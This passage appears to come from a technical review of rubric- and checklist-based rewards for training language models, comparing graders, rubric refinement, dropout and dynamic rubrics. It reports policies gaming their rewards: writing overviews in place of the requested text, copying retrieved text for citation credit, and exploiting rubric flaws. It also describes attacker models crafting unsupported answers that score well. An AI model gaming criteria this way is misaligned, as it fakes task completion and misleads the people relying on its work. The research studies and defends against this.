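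The best method overall gave a single rating based on the whole prompt-specific rubric. It beat adding up individual verdicts with fixed weights, so separate verdicts weren't the reason these rubrics succeeded. Compared with ratings from a grader that had no rubric, it improved the policy's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond (relative gains). *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that grading everything in one call was risky, but its grader still had to return a verdict on every criterion. A grader that gives a single rating may also take account of flaws that the rubric leaves out.

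A further set of runs suggests what the rubrics contributed. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the grader used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

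A reference answer without a rubric worked about as well as a rubric without a reference answer. Much of a rubric's advantage may therefore come from specifying what a good answer contains rather than from making the grader consistent. HealthBench also favors rubric training somewhat, because it scores responses against rubrics.

With all four graders, rubrics led to a better policy than ratings given without a rubric, but the benefit ranged from 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen grader to 4.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Gunjal and colleagues say that rubrics make the choice of grader less important, though the effect was small. Scores differed by up to 2.9 points across graders with rubrics and 3.4 without.

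### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing the better of two responses. In the first, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a checklist for each instruction and scored both responses on every item, with help from small programs for checks such as word counts. In the second, a reward model scored the responses. In the third, the same Qwen model scored them without a checklist. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

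InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows every part of a detailed instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test more general requests.

| Source of preferences | RewardBench, reasoning | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 98.1 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
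| ArmoRM reward model | 97.3 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen without a checklist | – | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen with a checklist | 88.5 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The reward models picked the preferred response more often than the checklists did on most of RewardBench, but only training with checklists improved the policy on every test. The paper's title overstates this result, because training with Skywork produced a better policy for general requests. Checklists mostly break an instruction into its requirements, which InFoBench and FollowBench also score.

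The same Qwen model was much less useful without a checklist. It gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the garbled mixture 0.

Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for each item. When they averaged three, five or ten instead, the trained model did about as well on InFoBench, but its gains on FollowBench became less consistent, particularly for requirements about content or a described situation. Averaging more scores thus helped most with the harder, more ambiguous requirements. Grading took 92 hours with 25 scores and 40 hours with five.

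### What narrow criteria leave out

In early runs, some policies learned to satisfy their checklists by writing an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one broad item to every checklist, which required the response to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and match the request's tone. This item is vaguer than is usually advised, but it covers a failure that the narrow items missed.

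Wider coverage doesn't always produce a better policy, because an added criterion can mostly add errors to the reward. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the essential criteria, the HealthBench score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. But removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference, perhaps because the model that wrote the rubrics was bad at predicting which mistakes a policy would make. *RubricHub* (2026) reports that adding penalties made policies worse on HealthBench, and attributes this to graders' low accuracy on negative criteria.

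Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical policies that improved on HealthBench but lost rubric-free comparisons, so HealthBench may not measure what a policy loses without penalties.

### Telling excellent responses from good ones

A rubric can be specific and cover a great deal, yet give the same score to every strong response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most. They analyze training with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The ideal result of such training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in true quality, and the rewards are spread in the same way but put some responses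 in the wrong order. After training, average true quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with reward $u$. The exponential gives far more weight to high rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the tenth with the highest rewards, and less than 1% come from the lower half.

For example, one reward might reverse the order of the better half of responses, and another the order of the worse half. Both rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and both start with an average quality of 0.50. As the penalty weakens, quality rises toward 1 under the reward with errors in the worse half. Under the reward with errors in the better half, it rises to about 0.63 and then falls back to 0.50, because a response of middling quality gets the highest reward. Overall accuracy doesn't show which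 reward will cause this overoptimization.

To improve rubrics, Zhang and colleagues collected responses from stronger models. They scored these with the current rubric, gave the top two to GPT-4.1, and had it revise the rubric to capture the differences between them. Repeating this step concentrates the comparisons on the best responses. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response met.

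They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pairs from a wider set of strong models. Accuracy is how often the rubric score matched a judge's preference between two strong responses, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | Accuracy on strong responses | Win rate, medical prompts | HealthBench |
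|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| After one good pair | 42.2% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| After one great pair | 45.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| After four great pairs | 49.2% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| After four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so it may have favored responses that fit them. But HealthBench scores rose too, which makes this bias less likely to explain the whole gain. The win rate fell rapidly after about 60 steps of training on the initial rubrics. With the most refined rubrics, it began to fall after about 160 steps, so refinement delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

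The experiment only partly supports the theory, because it doesn't isolate the effect of a rubric's ability to distinguish responses. A criterion about urgent imaging, for example, separates two responses but also adds a medical requirement that the rubric had missed. The most common revisions (16.7%) required a response to state or justify something explicitly, while only 6.6% introduced penalties. Refining rubrics this way could worsen their emphasis on what a response includes.

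### Splitting and weighting criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, separate three goals. Each criterion should help identify the better response, the set should cover the important aspects of quality, and the criteria shouldn't repeat one another. Their method splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses meet. It discards new criteria that favor a weaker model's response over a stronger model's, along with duplicates, and then reduces the weight of criteria that tend to go together. They justify this with a bound on the chance of picking the worse response, which shrinks as the following ratio grows:

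$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

$w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ is how strongly each criterion favors the better response on average, and $\Sigma$ describes the size of the criteria's errors and how correlated they are. For two criteria with equal weights, a $\mu$ of 0.2 each and an error variance of 1 each, the ratio is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 if their errors are independent. If the second criterion restates the first, the ratio is 0.4²/4 = 0.04, the same as for one criterion alone. Splitting "explains the risks" into five near-identical items would therefore add no information, and with equal weights it would make risks count five times as much relative to everything else.

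On JudgeBench, GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric. With rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone, accuracy fell to 42.9%, so explicit criteria can be worse than none. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o saw sample responses before writing the rubric, and to 73.3% with the full method. The average number of criteria also grew from 7.4 to about 20, so coverage and discrimination again changed together.

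In training, the new rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for other rubrics. These gains are weak evidence of quality, because each policy's reward comes from its own rubrics, and a rubric that most responses already satisfy leaves little room for improvement. The policy trained on the new rubrics also scored highest on two separate benchmarks, BiGGen Bench and the hard part of HealthBench, which is better evidence.

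### Testing rubrics before training

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. An attacking model read each rubric and wrote a response meant to score well on it. The attack succeeded if the response scored at least as high as an honest answer while making claims the evidence didn't support.

One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. One criterion in Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit for the answer "0.0%", which treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect. A response with that figure scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. Graders would easily agree on such a specific criterion, but it rewards a false inference.

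Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 questions that Qin and colleagues selected for difficulty, they succeeded on 36% to 98%, but none succeeded against rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence allowed. These rates are uncertain, because changing only the model that checked the claims raised the success rate for one set of attacks from 33% to 76%. Qin and colleagues also didn't train a policy.

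Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, used such attacks to repair rubrics before training. They distinguish omitted criteria, a failure of coverage, from underspecified criteria, a failure of specificity. If a rubric checks only that a response names Paris as the capital of France, the response can add that Paris is in Asia without losing points. That criterion is specific, but the rubric omits Paris's location. A criterion that asks for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain is underspecified, so a wrong definition can pass.

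In each round, one model writes a flawed response that satisfies the whole rubric, and another confirms that the flaw is serious. A third revises the rubric so that the response loses credit. Over up to seven rounds, this raised accuracy on pairs with known preferences from 70.1% to 77.1%, averaged over nine test sets. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Describing possible flaws without writing a response raised average accuracy only to 71.7%.

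The same study trained three small Qwen policies with GRPO on rubrics from five methods. One method wrote rubrics directly from the prompt, and two others, TICK and RocketEval, turned the prompt into a more detailed checklist. The table shows results averaged over the three policies, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Rubrics | Accuracy on preference pairs | BiGGen Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
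|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policies) | – | 69.3 | 28.2 | 50.7 |
| Direct | 70.1% | 69.8 | 30.1 | 51.6 |
| TICK | 71.0% | 70.3 | 29.5 | 50.9 |
| RocketEval | 73.0% | 70.4 | 30.4 | 52.7 |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 74.0% | 71.3 | 32.2 | 52.3 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 72.0 | 33.5 | 53.8 |

More detailed checklists alone helped little. TICK's checklists were slightly more accurate than the direct rubrics but led to lower scores on two of the three benchmarks. Overall, though, rubrics that were more accurate on preference pairs tended to produce better policies. In Xie and colleagues' comparison of five graders, by contrast, higher agreement with the reference was not associated with better policies.

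Xie and colleagues checked verdicts on individual criteria, which can all be right even if the rubric omits something important. The other study measured accuracy on preference pairs, which is how often the total score favors the better response. This accuracy also falls when a rubric omits something that separates the two responses, so it may be more useful to check before training. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from five sets of rubrics, GPT-4.1 judged all the policies, and several of the differences are smaller than one point.

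## Trials of averaging, filtering and varying the grader's verdicts

If consistency alone made a reward a good training target, policies should get better when the reward is made more consistent and worse when it is made less consistent. Researchers have now tried both changes.

### Combining two graders

Liu and colleagues compared five graders by training Qwen3-4B-Base with each. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the lowest score of the five (0.296), and training with GPT-4o-mini produced the highest (0.339). The difference between these two graders (0.043) was larger than the gain from training with Gemini (0.039).

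They then paired graders. The simplest combined reward is the average of the two graders' overall ratings. A more elaborate version gives more weight to the more confident grader. It uses the probabilities $p_j(k)$ that grader $j$ assigns to each rating $k$ from 1 to 5:

$$E_j=\sum_k k\,p_j(k),\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}_j},\qquad R=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

$E_j$ is the grader's expected rating, $\mathrm{Var}_j$ is the variance of its ratings under those probabilities, and $c_j$ is its confidence. Suppose two graders rate an answer to the bicarbonate question. The first puts all its probability on a 4, and the second splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has a confidence of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The weighted rating is (4 + 1.5)/1.5 = 3.67, so the reward is 0.73 instead of the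 0.70 that equal weights would give.

Liu and colleagues also tried ignoring responses on which the graders strongly disagree, meaning those with

$$d=\frac{\max_j r_j-\min_j r_j}{L-1}>\tau$$

where $r_j$ is a grader's rating and $L$ is the top of the scale. With $\tau = 0.30$, the limit on a five-point scale is a gap of 1.2 points. The answer above has a gap of 1 and still counts. If the graders had given it 5 and 3, its reward would have become the average of the remaining responses in the group, which makes its advantage zero.

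The table includes a second evaluation because GPT-4o-mini, the usual evaluator, was also one of the training graders.

| Grader in training | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| The same, without strong disagreements | 0.347 | 0.322 |
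| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | – |
| The same, without strong disagreements | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Plain averaging did much worse than DeepSeek alone. Averaging two graders' verdicts only halves a bias that one of them has, and it does not reduce a bias they share.

Confidence weighting is a more direct test of consistency, because a grader that puts nearly all its probability on one rating would repeat that rating if asked again. Without the filter, it led to a lower score than either grader did separately. It helped only when combined with the filter, where switching from plain integer ratings to confidence-weighted ones raised the score for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini from 0.295 to 0.364. But this switch also replaced whole-number ratings with expected ratings, which can take any value between 1 and 5, so finer rewards may explain some of the gain.

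### What the filter removed

The filter keeps responses on which the graders agree, but its success doesn't necessarily show that inter-grader agreement makes a better target, because most of the disagreements had a systematic cause. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about 25% of responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. For example, one rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. A response argued that overriding it could be justified, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The filter therefore mostly withheld credit that a lenient grader would have given. Withholding that credit had little effect by itself, raising the score from 0.339 to 0.342 when GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped to filter.

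The best combination kept its lead when GLM-5.3-Flash did the scoring. The filtered average of Gemini and DeepSeek didn't, and fell below DeepSeek alone.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's grades led to a score of 0.314 without a filter, and to 0.273, 0.330 and 0.301 when the filter removed 2%, 5% and 9% of responses. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% should hurt and removing 5% should help, so luck in individual training runs is a likely explanation. The intervals for HealthBench don't account for such luck, because they reflect only the choice of test prompts. On GPQA Diamond, where Liu and colleagues trained five policies per method, the best combination reached 41.2% and the best single grader 40.6%, which is not a significant difference.

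Training with a single grader also made the policy's responses longer in every case for which Liu and colleagues report lengths. The average response grew from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 with Gemini and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's reward cut its policy's responses from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score on the subset from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that rise may have occurred because the test cut off long answers.

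### Weighting criteria by difficulty and discrimination

Another remedy leaves the verdicts alone and changes how much each one counts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use item response theory, as Choi and colleagues did, but with the criteria in place of the exam questions. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, gives criterion $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. A response of quality $z$ then meets the criterion with probability

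$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the grader's latest verdicts keep it up to date as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

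Suppose two criteria carry equal points and both have a discrimination of 1, but their difficulties are 0 and 1. Under ordinary scoring, a response that meets only the easier criterion would tie with one that meets only the harder criterion. With this method and a prior variance of 1, the first response has an estimated quality of 0.25 and the second 0.30. The grader's verdict on a criterion with low discrimination barely changes the estimate.

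With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this method raised the average share of criteria met across four test sets by 1.7 percentage points from the 73.4% reached with ordinary scoring. There was no similar gain with the other two policies, as the score was 0.2 points lower with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run. The method produced shorter responses on every dataset with all three policies, which is unusual for rubric training.

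Yazdani and colleagues asked the grader, GPT-5.5, for each verdict three times, and only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority. This left little room to make the grader more consistent across repeats, so the improvement with Qwen3.5-4B had to come from using the same verdicts differently.

They also added errors to the verdicts and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched the error-free ones. Their method gave a closer match than counting the criteria met when the errors fell on a subset of criteria. Counting did slightly better when the errors were spread evenly over all criteria or made the grader lenient toward longer responses. The method can discount an unreliable criterion, but it does not protect against a grader that rewards length across the whole rubric.

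### The same standard within an update, a different one at the next

*Consistency within an update* means that the grader applies the same criteria in the same way to every response to a prompt. It is easy to confuse with *constancy across training*, which means that the criteria stay the same from one step to the next. GRPO needs consistency within an update because it compares the responses to a prompt with one another, but its formula doesn't require constancy across training.

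At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* removes a new random share of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and scores every response in the group on the rest. The criteria that determine the reward therefore change from step to step, but the grader still checks the full rubric in one call, so its verdicts are just as repeatable as before.

The three responses to the bicarbonate question show the effect of leaving out one of the four criteria:

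| Criterion left out | Rewards for A, B, C | Advantages for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.33, 0.67 | +1.22, −1.22, 0 |
| Applies the formula | 1.00, 0, 1.00 | +0.71, −1.41, +0.71 |
| Recommends the dose | 1.00, 0.50, 0.50 | +1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |

Response C's score rises under one selection and falls under the other, though no verdict has changed. The comparison within each row is still fair because every response is scored on the same selection. If each response had its own selection, two identical copies of C could earn 1.00 and 0.50, and the policy would learn from a score difference that reflects no difference between the responses.

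The experiments trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the policies on separate benchmarks with their own rubrics, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows the average scores Claude gave between steps 400 and 600, by which time exploitation had usually begun.

| Field and policy size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
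|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score in these runs and hardly changed the reward on the full training rubrics. For the 8B medical policy, the researchers also tried rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. Only 60% did worse than no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover the main aspects of a good answer. The researchers recommend rates of 30% to 50%.

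The medical gains may be partly luck. Two training runs of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. The table contains the better run, and the gain of 3.0 points disappears with the other. The science gains of about seven points are harder to dismiss as luck, though each comes from a single run.

Dropout mostly helped late in training. The best scores along the way were similar with and without it, but the 8B science policy then fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. A short calculation suggests why. Let $u_i$ be a response's lead over its group before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, $f$ the dropout rate, and $\delta_{ki}$ the difference between the response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. If dropout removes each criterion independently,

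$$\mathbb{E}[u_i]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{ki},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{ki}^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, which GRPO cancels out when it standardizes the rewards. But dropout also adds noise, especially for a response whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. A response that uses a trick to satisfy a single criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than one that is better in many small ways. The researchers offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism. It is consistent with the finding that dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

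Repeated criteria reduce the effect. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain depends on which pair of runs they compared, because ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the earlier pair.

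### Rubrics that follow the policy

Dropout varies which parts of a fixed rubric count. Other methods write new criteria during training, partly because responses can end up with similar scores on a fixed rubric. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, policies reached about 95% of the possible reward on fixed rubrics within about 25 steps, which left little room for rewards to differ between responses.

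*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from rubrics written by people. At every step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt, each pair with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version of it. It turns the differences into about eight new criteria, which apply to every response in the group. The next time the prompt comes up, o3-mini starts again from the human rubric.

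They motivate this with a bound on how far the update can stray from the one that a complete rubric would give:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_{\text{missing}}\rVert_1$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $w_{\text{missing}}$ holds the weights of the criteria that the rubric lacks. The bound assumes that the grader applies the existing criteria correctly, so it is an argument for covering more criteria and doesn't depend on the rubric changing over time.

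The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GPQA figures come from separate runs on expert science and mathematics prompts.

| Rubric in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
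| Human-written, plus new criteria at each step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

New criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over the human rubrics, but by only 2.4 points after adjustment for length. Adding a fixed list of general criteria did just as well on the adjusted measure, although a second variant of the method that compared the policy with its original version reached 31.5. The gain of 1.9 points on GPQA Diamond is about four questions.

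*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the grading standard constant. Shao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long, cited answers. Each prompt has permanent criteria based on an initial web search. During training, another model adds criteria for useful facts that the trained model has found and for bad habits it has picked up, such as copying retrieved text word for word to earn credit for accurate citations. Removing these added criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. Both kinds of rubric did better than a control with random rewards, which was included because such rewards had improved some Qwen models before.

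The grader made less difference here than one might expect. The policy started from Qwen3-8B, with an average score of 53.9 before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the average was 58.3 when Qwen3-8B also graded responses and wrote criteria, and 59.6 when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini filled those roles.

These comparisons don't show whether changing the rubric helps in itself or whether the later rubrics were simply better. *RARE* (2026) tested this more cleanly by training two copies of a partly trained policy on the same data in the same order, one with the original rubric and the other with a revised one. The copy trained with the revised rubric finished ahead in all three types of video task. Both rubrics stayed fixed for the 20 training steps, so the benefit came from the revised rubric's content. A developer who had known that content in advance might not have needed to change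 the rubric during training.

### Criteria chosen because they separate responses

The most thorough version of this idea is in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026). One model sees all eight responses to a prompt and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for that set, and a grader with fixed weights applies them. The same response could therefore get a different reward in different company. The criterion writer learns partly from a reward for separating the responses:

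$$R_{\text{sep}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

where $\bar v_m$ is the share of responses that meet criterion $m$. A criterion that half of them meet earns the most, and one that all or none of them meet earns nothing.

Separation does not measure quality, since reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged. The reward can even favor randomly graded criteria over reliable ones. With eight responses, a criterion with 50/50 random verdicts has an average $\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)$ of 0.22, while a reliable criterion that two of the eight responses meet has 0.19. DR Tulu runs a similar risk when it keeps the added criteria whose scores vary most. Repeat agreement therefore matters more when a method selects criteria by spread, because it helps distinguish real differences from noise. Even reliable criteria can be bad choices. In the experiments for *Rubric Dropout*,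 a method that gives more weight to criteria with varied verdicts scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The researchers suspect that it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

As a safeguard, DynamicRubric also rewards the criterion writer when the criteria it wrote for the policy's responses correctly order another set of responses with known rankings. This additional reward raised average accuracy on preference benchmarks from 56.9% to 58.1%. Without the reward for separation, accuracy was 52.7%.

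Policies trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 58.5% for a policy trained on fixed rubrics from a much larger model. This comparison isn't a fair test of changing rubrics, because only the smaller criterion writer had special training. In a more informative experiment, the researchers updated the criterion writer on the new policy's responses after one round of training, then continued training the policy with either the old or the updated writer. Training with the updated writer led to larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. Both writers produced new criteria for every group, so the larger gains came from updating the writer as the policy changed.

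### Keeping track of progress

When the rubric changes, the training reward no longer shows whether the policy is improving. In *DRACO*, policies trained on changing rubrics averaged 67% and 74% of the possible reward, because the method looks for criteria that some responses will fail. But the main policy scored 91% on fixed rubrics it had never trained on, close to the policies trained on those rubrics.

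Two methods keep reward comparisons meaningful when the rubric changes. *HarnessRL* (2026) applies the old and new rubrics to the same recorded group of responses, so that a change in reward can't come from the policy. *MetaRubric* (2026) holds the rubric fixed during each training stage. Between stages, it gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails and clarifies ambiguous wording without changing the core meaning. Holding the rubric fixed gives many updates the same standard, but it also gives the policy longer to exploit a flaw.

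Yang and colleagues, who repaired rubrics with simulated attacks before training, object that rubrics which follow the policy adapt only to behavior it has already produced. The policy may therefore earn reward for a trick over many updates before a new criterion penalizes it.
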